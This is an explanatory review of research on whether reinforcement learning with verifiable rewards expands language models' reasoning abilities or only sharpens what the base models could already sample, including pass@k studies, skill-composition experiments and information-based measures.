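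A trained model can outscore its base model with one attempt per problem but fall behind when both get many attempts. For example, a base model might have a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of ten test problems. After training, it might have a 50% chance per attempt on seven of them and no chance on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would average 35% and the base model 1%. The base model would catch up at about 120 attempts, and with 256 it would solve 92% of the problems while the trained model solved 70%.

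### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such crossings in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models that other teams had trained with RLVR, mostly versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, with the base models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem, using the same prompt for both models and no solved examples. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions with pictures. The starting models for those tests had already had some post-training, because RLVR works less reliably on a pure base model for these tasks.

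The RLVR models scored higher with one attempt. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another comparison, on the 2024 AIME, the trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but lost its lead as the number of attempts grew.

The trained models mostly solved problems that their starting models could also solve. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a group of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

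Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems, which let them follow one model over time. The table gives its scores on those problems and on 821 new ones of the same kind.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
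| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, coverage of the new problems at 256 attempts had fallen by less than a point, or about seven problems. Three of the six training algorithms Yue and colleagues tried scored slightly higher than the base model on this measure, and all six did on MATH500, an easier test. These results don't support the claim that base models always win at large k. At first, training multiplied the single-attempt score and barely changed coverage. Coverage clearly fell only later, when the single-attempt score was still rising quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on new ones. That looks like overfitting to the 2,000 training problems.

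Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit of what RLVR can achieve. They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the more likely of its own answers, though they checked this on only two AIME problems.

Their test can detect an expansion when there is one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained by SFT on worked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, a procedure called distillation. Its pass@k curve stayed well above its base model's throughout. In RLVR, by contrast, the model learned only from its own attempts.

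### Lucky guesses

An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Luck could therefore account for much of a base model's high score when it is allowed many attempts.

The programming results are the best evidence against this worry, because programs almost never pass a full set of tests by accident, and the curves crossed there too. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound solution. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one sound solution. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing any reasoning, which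 left 18. The base model solved seven hard ones, with sound reasoning in five of the six clear cases. The trained model solved six, four of them with sound reasoning. Guessing therefore explains very little of the GSM8K results. It may explain a fair amount of the AIME results, but the numbers are too small to say how much.

It is also hard to decide what counts as sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning, and one of them contains two errors that cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four listed items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the correct answer of 73. Its final equation is right, so the answer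 is not a pure guess, but a careful examiner would not give the solution full marks.

Wen, Liu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires the written reasoning ("chain of thought") to be correct as well as the final answer. Suppose a base model gets the right answer to a problem 2% of the time, but only one in twenty of those answers follows from valid reasoning. With 256 attempts, it has a 99% chance of at least one right answer but only a 23% chance of one with valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues conclude from their own repeated-sampling experiments that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve by reasoning.

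The objection to ordinary pass@k is sound, but it applies most strongly to tests with short numerical answers and less strongly to the programming results. The stricter measure also requires a person or another model to mark the reasoning, and either could easily miss a pair of errors like those in the printed example.

### Gains that the total conceals

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model past its base. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a 2025 study called ProRL argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the boundary of what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base. But coverage shrank with longer training in Yue and colleagues' own run, so the number of steps can't be the only factor. The variety of the training problems and the details of the algorithm probably matter too.

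A falling total can also hide real gains. If training makes five problems solvable and eight others unsolvable, pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but losses elsewhere increasingly cancelled out the gain.

Some of that movement would happen without any training. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, and a second batch of 256 from the same model would then have a 23% chance of solving it. Another experiment in the study is more convincing because it compares totals. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates could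 produce progressively larger declines. This suggests that coverage shrinks partly because models keep being trained on problems they can already solve.

A model usually learns least from the hardest problems, because RLVR has nothing to reinforce when every attempt is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that sharpening the model's output can also eliminate some of its rare solutions. The study argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can overcome this limit. This is plausible, because practice on easier problems could help the model solve harder ones occasionally, which would give training something to reinforce.

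*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) observes that repeated attempts and automatic checking are most useful on problems that a model solves only occasionally. A model that loses the ability to solve these problems during training is less useful to anyone who can run many attempts, even if its first answer is better. The paper recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model did not. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

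### Starting reinforcement learning early

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* instead attributes the shrinking coverage to doing SFT first. The researchers pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters and applied RLVR to versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised the single-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first ran SFT on the same questions, SFT raised pass@32 and RLVR then slightly lowered it. They suggest that SFT had already given the model solutions to those questions, so RLVR mostly refined them instead of finding new ones.

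This is good evidence that the order of training matters. It is weaker evidence that RLVR created abilities, because the experiment stopped at 32 attempts. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 28% chance of solving it within 32 attempts, so pass@32 can rise a lot because rare successes become common. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the curves often crossed only after more than 32 attempts. Some runs from the earliest saved versions failed to improve, and the reported scores come from the runs that worked.

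The effect of RLVR still depended on pretraining. On MATH, a harder benchmark, RLVR worked less well until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but not the gain from RLVR. SFT on about 23 different solutions per problem, instead of one, beat RLVR when the model had 8 or 32 attempts, so a wide enough range of examples increased coverage more than the model's own exploration did.

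*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, found that reinforcement learning on chess gave only limited gains when it started from weakly pretrained models. It could raise the single-attempt score without consistently raising pass@16, and in harder positions it sometimes reinforced wrong moves. The two studies differ on how early reinforcement learning becomes useful, perhaps because chess differs from school arithmetic, but both found that pretraining strongly affects the result.

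### Inside the trained model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines what changes inside a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, during RLVR on mathematics. Du, Tang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained it on activity from the base model and all the later versions together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. About ten features changed substantially, mostly in the last layers. Those that grew stronger were active on things like arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps.

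The researchers marked every answer in two ways. Strict marking required the right number inside the answer tags, while lenient marking accepted it anywhere. A short period of RLVR raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one example, both models reached the answer 7, but only the trained one put it in the tags. Strengthening the same features in the untrained model raised its strict score to 19.2%, so those features were enough to produce most of the effect.

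*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also finds that the improvement is in the model's output. It concludes that RLVR changes the final distribution of answers without reshaping internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Du and colleagues then took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. They sampled 64 answers to each from the model from before RLVR, and it solved all 29 at least once. The problems were not very hard for it. It got them right in 23.5% of attempts on average, and had been counted as failing them because its answer was wrong when it always chose the likeliest token. The result is strong evidence that RLVR made existing successes more reliable on these problems, but it doesn't show what happens on problems that the base model solves once in ten thousand attempts or never.

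Longer training improved more than the format. When the researchers continued for 2,000 steps without decaying the learning rate, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The published figures fit a test of 120 questions, so the gain is about 13 questions, and luck may account for some of it. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps and mostly concerned format, while reasoning improved slowly. A study that stops early will therefore tend to find that training draws out abilities the model already had.

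The researchers also found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing them on in the untrained model raised its score by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. These features stayed active while the trained model worked through a problem, but faded in the untrained model. Keeping a computation going for longer is hard to classify as either an old ability or a new one.

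### How far a base model limits its successors

Li and Liu's idea of accessible support helps organize these results. Accessible support is the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice within a stated budget. They distinguish four regimes by how a behaviour relates to the base model before training.

| Regime | The base model before training | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and the training examples or preferences cover it | Make it steadier |
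| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to find with many samples | Make the rare successes common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Would have to get through several unlikely steps in a row | Change how attempts are made, for instance with search, tools or rewards for single steps |
| Unsupported | Gives it no probability | Supply new information or use a different model |

Du and colleagues' 29 problems are examples of tail reweighting. As an example of a barrier, suppose a solution needs five steps and the model has a 5% chance of getting each one right. The model would then produce a complete solution about once in 3.2 million attempts. If a program could confirm each step before the model went on, the model would need about 20 tries per step, or 100 in all.

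Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help to create capabilities in such cases, but they attribute those capabilities to the search, tools or feedback that come with it. This is reasonable, though the boundaries between the regimes depend on the number of samples allowed. With 10 million samples, the five-step solution would count as tail reweighting. Li and Liu treat the last regime as a limiting case because, strictly speaking, it is empty for ordinary language models.

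Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a mathematical version of the barrier. They study a simplified language model that writes responses of $N$ tokens, choosing each from $V$ possibilities. Every prompt has exactly one correct response, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for anything else. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, training can bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ with a number of reward checks of roughly

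$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $\gamma$ measures how clearly the right next token can be separated from the wrong ones. A success rate of 1% adds 100 to the bracket and a rate of one in a million adds a million, which is expensive but possible. If the base model does no better than chance, however, $1/\alpha$ is $V^N$. In one of their experiments $V$ was 32 and $N$ was 128, which makes $V^N$ more than $10^{192}$.

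The training needed for a whole set of problems depends on the ones the base model is worst at. Suppose the model has at least a 1% chance of answering correctly on 90% of the problems and a one-in-a-trillion chance on the rest. It takes little training to bring the overall error down to just above 10%, but getting below 10% means solving some of the remaining problems, which raises the $1/\alpha$ term from a hundred to a trillion. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no learning method that gets only right-or-wrong feedback on complete responses can avoid this.

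Feedback on each token removes the barrier. If a program can check after every token whether the response is correct so far, the number of checks grows with $N \times V$, which is 4,096 in the same experiment. In that experiment, the base model gave the correct responses a probability below $10^{-12}$ for 4 of 32 groups of inputs. Rewarding complete responses during training improved none of these four groups, while rewarding each token improved their average.

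The theorem explains well why RLVR stalls on problems with no correct attempts, but it makes strong assumptions, namely that only the model's last layer learns and that the features it works with are fixed. Real problems have many acceptable solutions, so a model is far more likely to write one of them than any particular string. The impossibility result also concerns worst cases. In a real network, practice on easy problems may help with hard ones, as advocates of a curriculum hope. The theorem therefore shows only that rewards for final answers can't be guaranteed to take a model beyond its base.

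### From "it can sample it" to "it could already do it"

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and RLVR raises this to ninety in a hundred. There is some truth in saying that the model could already solve the problem, because it wrote the solution before it received any reward. If luck can't explain that success, the parameters must already have held most of what was needed.

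But a pass@k test relies on an answer key to pick out the right answer from k attempts. After RLVR, the model usually gives the right answer on its first attempt, so it does some of the selecting that the key did before.

In Yue and colleagues' experiment, RLVR raised the single-attempt score from 10.2% to 28.3% on problems that were not used in training. The model must therefore have learned something about which approaches tend to work on problems of that kind, not just which particular answers were right. A base model that writes some good solutions but mostly bad ones lacks this knowledge. If a skill is reliable success on a kind of task, then RLVR gave the model a skill, even if the base model could already produce each solution.

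The difference grows with the length of the task. Take a job with 20 steps, and assume that each succeeds or fails independently. A model with a 25% chance at each step finishes the job about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises the chance per step to 90%, it finishes 12% of the time, and 30 attempts are almost certain to include a success. Each step was easy to find by sampling the base model, so a test of single steps would classify the training as elicitation. For the whole job, the same training brought success from far outside any realistic budget to well within it. (Whether models also have to learn how to combine steps is a further question.)

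The inference therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that the model could produce the solution given a certain number of samples and a checker. It doesn't establish that the model had the skill. Anyone who concludes that it did should also accept that RLVR destroys capabilities whenever pass@256 falls, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLVR only brings out what was already there.

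A better test of whether the base model already had the skill is to see if a prompt can make it reliable on its first attempt, since this needs no answer key. Du and colleagues report that the base model scored 39.6% on GSM8K without solved examples in its prompt and 74.8% with them, almost as high as the 76.0% it scored after RLVR without examples. The model therefore seems to have had nearly all of the skill needed for GSM8K before RLVR. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the base model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from RLVR, which raised it to 61.4%. This may understate what the base model could do, because the same examples lowered the trained model's score to 45.0%, which suggests that they were poorly suited to the test.

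### Small models and frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and from fairly short training on mathematics. Even within that range, findings don't always carry over from one model size to another. Du and colleagues found the same strengthening of format features in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of whether those features cause the improvement were inconclusive in the two larger models.

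Some of the findings should hold at any model size. RLVR can only reinforce what a model produces during training. A stronger base model will produce more kinds of correct solution, which gives RLVR more to amplify. If such a model already solves nearly every problem in a benchmark within a few attempts, further gains in its single-attempt score will look like elicitation almost by definition.

Other differences suggest that reinforcement learning creates more new capability at the frontier. Developers now use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, and the chess study found that the best share for pretraining tends to fall as the total computing budget grows. If reasoning improves slowly after format has settled, as in Du and colleagues' longer run, studies of short runs will underestimate what long ones can add. Frontier models also practise on long tasks in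 which they run programs, use tools and respond to the results. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction could overcome the limits they found. Li and Liu list it among the mechanisms that can create capabilities, because the results of a program or a search contain information that the base model may never have had.

So we shouldn't infer from a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME results that a frontier model's abilities were all present before reinforcement learning. Outsiders usually can't check, because companies rarely release the base models behind their best systems. A developer could check by testing its base model on long tasks that the finished model completes reliably, giving it solved examples, the same tools and many attempts. If the base model still almost never succeeded, elicitation would be a poor explanation of the gain.

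## Whether combining old skills makes a new one

Suppose a model can sort the letters of a word and can also delete any letter that repeats the one before it. Sorting "banana" gives "aaabnn", and deleting the repeats then gives "abn". The opposite order gives "aaabnn", because "banana" has no adjacent repeats to delete. If the model does each operation correctly alone but fails when a question combines them, it isn't obvious whether it lacks a skill.

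If a skill is reliable success on a specified kind of task, then the model lacks the skill of answering nested questions. But errors in the individual operations can explain some of its failures. A model that gets each operation right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will answer 81% of two-step questions and 73% of three-step questions correctly. Only a score well below those figures suggests that the model lacks some ability beyond performing the individual operations.

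### Nested string functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports far lower scores on combined skills. The researchers wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could learn what each one did only from their training. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received the definitions and worked out the results of single functions. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 examples that remained. In the second stage, the model saw only the names. It practised on one group of functions and was tested on nested combinations of the others.

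After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model answered about 90% of single-function questions correctly, but under 25% of questions that chained two functions and almost none that chained three. After reinforcement learning on chains of two, with a reward only for the correct final string, it scored 64% on new chains of two, just under 30% on chains of three and about 15% on chains of four, although it had never trained on chains longer than two. Its score still fell faster with length than it would if errors on each function were independent, perhaps because longer chains can produce longer strings.

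Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the models' answers to the triples by type of error. Before the practice on pairs, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the nesting, and most of the rest came from misreading it. Afterwards, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and its most common failure was an error in a single function. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) also found that recognizing the combination and matching each skill to the right step are crucial for models that only receive examples in the prompt.

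The training method mattered as well as the practice problems. When Yuan and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to pairs, it reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) offer an explanation in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar in which a program could check every step. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning, the model began to replace "bae" directly with "a", a shortcut that merges the two rules and was not in its pretraining data. Fine-tuning on successful answers produced many more invalid shortcuts, because it trains the model to copy every step of those answers, including harmless mistakes. Reinforcement learning also makes a step less likely if it is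 more common in failed answers to the same problem.

The shortcuts let the model solve problems that were too long to finish one rule at a time. The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar expansion. On chains of five functions, the model that had practised pairs led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, its lead shrank as attempts increased, the pattern Yue and colleagues reported for pass@k. Both patterns appeared in the same model, so a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could hide the expansion.

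This is good evidence that training added something, but part of the gain may have come from reversing a side effect of the first training stage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could presumably follow two stated instructions in a row before fine-tuning. The first stage then trained it on many questions with one function each, which may have made it apply only one function even when a question had two. Putting a few solved two-function questions in the model's prompt before reinforcement learning would help test this.

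What the model learned also helped with Countdown, a different task in which it has to reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers, for example 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model that had learned basic Countdown and the single string functions solved about 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs raised it to 35%, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown. The gain was much smaller on four-number problems, where the best model solved only about 6%. A model that had practised string pairs but had not learned basic Countdown failed completely.

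### When practice on the parts is not enough

In mathematics, too, practice on separate skills often does little for their combination. For each pair of skills they studied, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems that required only one of the skills, then tested it on problems that required both. The model's score on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, but on most of the combined problems it gained only a few points or nothing. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, and those gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model had no incentive to learn to combine skills because its training included no combined problems.

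*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of a model trained for the same number of steps, one on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and the other on sequences of operations. Practising single operations did little to improve performance on sequences. Practising sequences improved performance on sequences and usually kept or improved the score on single operations. The difference was largest on a task that splits a computation into branches and later merges the results. The models hardly ever failed at a single operation in this task, but the score of the copy that had practised only single operations quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

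They also prove a limit on how often a model can fail at a sequence of $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C_T\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate on the single operations it practised. The factor $C_T$ measures how well the practice covered the situations that arise in a sequence, and under the theorem's assumptions it is normally at least $T$. With ten steps, an error rate of 1% and perfect coverage, the failure rate is at most 10%. If one situation is five times as common in the sequences as in practice, the limit rises to 50%. Branching tasks can produce situations that practice on single operations never covers, and then the theorem sets no limit.

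Practice on combinations can also fail. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in which 11 symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10 in scrambled order. In a combined problem, the answer to each part feeds into the next. One version of the model had some two-part problems in its supervised fine-tuning, while another had only single problems. Both then went through reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The first version improved substantially, and the second did not improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend the ability to combine skills but doesn't create it from scratch, and they acknowledge the tension with the string experiment.

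The two experiments differ in model size, amount of practice and much else, so we can't be sure why their results differ. The most plausible reason is that reinforcement learning started with harder combinations in one than in the other. Yuan and colleagues had their model practise pairs, the easiest combinations, and it evidently got enough of them right to learn from. The second version in *Select and Improve* started with combinations of three or more parts. Lucky guesses may have made learning from these harder. A model that picked one of the 11 symbols at random would be right about 9% of the time, so more than half of the groups of eight answers used in training would contain at least one correct answer that didn't come from combining the parts.

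Models that can already combine skills to some extent benefit from more practice. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) linked pairs of existing mathematics problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. For example, the solutions of $|2n - 7| = 3$ add up to 7, so the number 1 in another problem could be replaced with "Y", defined as 6 less than that sum. They trained some models on the original problems and others on linked pairs, then tested both on chains of three.

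| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The gains are large, but the models may not have become much better at combining skills. If the parts of a chain succeed independently, raising the success rate per part from 74% to 89% is enough to raise the smallest model's score from 40% to 69%. A more informative comparison kept the number of training problems equal. Training on linked pairs raised the smallest model's average on six ordinary benchmarks from 28.1% to 30.3%. Printing the same two problems one after the other without linking them lowered it to 24.8%, and linking them but supplying the intermediate value left it at 28.0%. The model therefore benefited from having to find and use the first answer, but only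 by about two points.

### Two measurements before training

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that we can't tell whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities unless we know what the model could do beforehand. Qu proposes measuring full-solution support and primitive coverage. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts, which is close to Li and Liu's accessible support. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out each component skill on its own. Together, the two measures define three regimes.

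| Regime | Complete solutions | Component skills | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Makes successes more frequent, with little gain at many attempts |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | Can teach the combination if some attempts succeed; otherwise the model needs examples, easier problems or rewards for single steps |
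| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one missing or unreliable | Little, until other training supplies what is missing |

A model may also solve whole problems but fail tests of their supposed components. Qu treats this as a sign that the evaluator chose the wrong components or tested them badly, or that the model is using a shortcut.

To classify a model, an evaluator first gets correct solutions from people, a program or a stronger model, and splits them into components. For the pencil question, the components might be 17 × 24 and 408 − 59. The evaluator then samples many complete answers, calculates pass@k for the largest practical k and checks the reasoning in some of the correct ones.

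Next, the evaluator tests each component separately, telling the model which operation to perform and giving it any earlier result it needs. If the model gets the multiplication right 98% of the time and the subtraction 95% of the time, its coverage is 95%, because Qu uses the lowest figure. The evaluator also gives the model the first steps of a correct solution and lets it finish. If the model solves the whole question in 3% of attempts but finishes correctly in 95% after being told that there are 408 pencils, it probably has trouble putting the steps together. The evaluator has to set the thresholds for "rare" and "reliable" before training, so that the outcome can't influence the classification.

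Qu tried this on three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem chained two to four operations and included both F and G. The models received different supervised training, then identical reinforcement learning. The table gives single-attempt percentage scores on new chains before and after reinforcement learning.

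| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 chains | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 chains | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

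After training on F and G separately, all three models did both operations almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test chains in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning then helped only Gemma. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, so a few successes may have been enough to start the learning. This supports the explanation above for the conflict between *Select and Improve* and the string experiment, though nobody has tested it directly.

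The evidence is stronger for full-solution support than for coverage. Reinforcement learning worked only where the model already produced some complete solutions, and perfect coverage was not enough for two of the three models. Three models improved even though their measured coverage was about zero. They had trained on F alone and then on 300 chains, and they used G correctly inside some chains but failed almost every question about G alone. Qu therefore accepts that the experiments don't yet show that coverage predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't.

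Still, models that knew the component skills evidently needed much less training to learn the combination. The same 100 chains did not help models that had practised only F, but they gave every model that had also practised G enough successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

### Who decides what the components are

The result can depend on how the experimenter divides a task into skills. If the components of the pencil question are multiplication and subtraction, a model that can do both but fails the question has a problem with composition. But the same model is missing a component if the experimenter also counts "solving two-step word problems" as one. Multiplication is itself a combination of simpler steps, since 17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4. The "single" problems in *Select and Improve* already contained two to five arithmetic steps, so the second version of the model had practised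 one kind of combining before it failed at another.

Even a single solution can be divided into skills in more than one way. In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora write Countdown solutions as trees and treat every subtree as a skill. This helps them separate the structure of a combination from its length. Under this definition, (95 + 18) − 14 and 95 + (18 − 14) use different skills to reach the same answer.

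Dividing a task into skills may also leave out something it needs. One example in *OMEGA* pairs finding the greatest common divisor of two integers with finding the real roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of $x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1$ and $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$, which is $x^2 + 1$. This polynomial has no real roots, so a model that looked for real roots shared by both polynomials would find none. The problem requires factorizing and the idea that polynomials, like integers, have common divisors, so failing it is weak evidence that the model can't combine what it learned.

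The objection is weaker against the string experiment. Yuan and colleagues taught each function separately, under a name that could not have appeared in the model's earlier training, so their division matches how the model was trained. For natural tasks, an evaluator has to test a division by its predictions. If multiplication and subtraction are components of the pencil question, improving either should help a model that can already combine them. An evaluator who changed the division after every failed prediction could explain any result, so the division should be fixed before training, as Qu requires.

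The string experiment also suggests an answer to the question about f and g. The model that failed on nested functions lacked a general skill, not one specific to any two functions. With 25 functions there are 625 ordered pairs and nearly 10 million chains of five, too many to teach one by one. Practice on some pairs helped with functions outside the practice set, with longer chains and even with Countdown. The simplest explanation is that the model learned one reusable skill, which is to work out the order of the operations and pass each result to the next.

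### General capability as the ability to combine skills

If a single ability to combine skills helps with many different tasks, it could be a large part of general capability. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a mathematical theory of how models come to combine skills. They treat each piece of text as drawing on several skills, picked at random from a long list. They define a model's competence at a skill by how well it answers questions about texts that use that skill. They assume that prediction errors fall with model size and training data in the regular way researchers have observed. From these assumptions they derive that competence at combinations of skills improves at essentially the same rate as competence at single skills.

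In a simplified calculation, a model that handles each skill correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will handle five at once 59% of the time. If its error rate halves to 5%, it can combine ten skills with about the same success. Better prediction would therefore let a model handle a rapidly growing range of combinations without training on each one. A list of 1,000 skills has about 8 trillion combinations of five, more than the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data, so a model that did well on random combinations of five could not have practised most of them.

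The calculation assumes that a model with the individual skills can also combine them, which was false for the string functions. The training data may explain the difference. Ordinary text nearly always mixes skills, so pretraining gives a model constant practice in combining them, whereas the string model was first trained on each function separately. Fine-tuning on examples that combine skills has a similar effect. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) found that smaller models trained to write texts combining two or three named language skills became better at combining four or five.

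Skill at combining other skills could also help explain why benchmark scores rise together. In Thomson's terms, it would be an ability that almost every difficult test shares, so improving it would raise scores in many subjects, even those with little else in common.

But a model also needs to have learned the individual skills. The string model that had never learned basic Countdown did not benefit from practicing on pairs. Likewise, He and colleagues found that their sequence-trained models improved only modestly on problems that required unfamiliar skills, such as working in several dimensions or translating a story into a formal task.

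## How much information training has to supply

Qu's tests depend on how an evaluator divides a task into component skills. Another approach avoids that choice by measuring how much information a model takes in from its training data before it does the task well. One word is enough to make a French speaker switch from English to French, but someone who has never learned French would need years of lessons. Similarly, making a model show an ability it already has should take little information, and giving it a new ability should take much more.

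### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues developed excess description length (EDL) to measure how many bits of information training has to supply. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, encoding that answer takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one sixteenth takes 4 bits. This number of bits is the loss that SFT minimizes, but with logarithms to base 2.

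They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on a training method. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's probabilities, so that likely answers get short codes. Bob decodes it, and both of them train their copies on it, which keeps the copies identical. They repeat this for each remaining answer. By the end Bob has all the answers and the trained model, although Alice never sent him any parameters.

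The total length of Alice's messages overstates what the model learned, because some of what she sent was unpredictable detail that won't help with new questions. EDL therefore subtracts the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new answers:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

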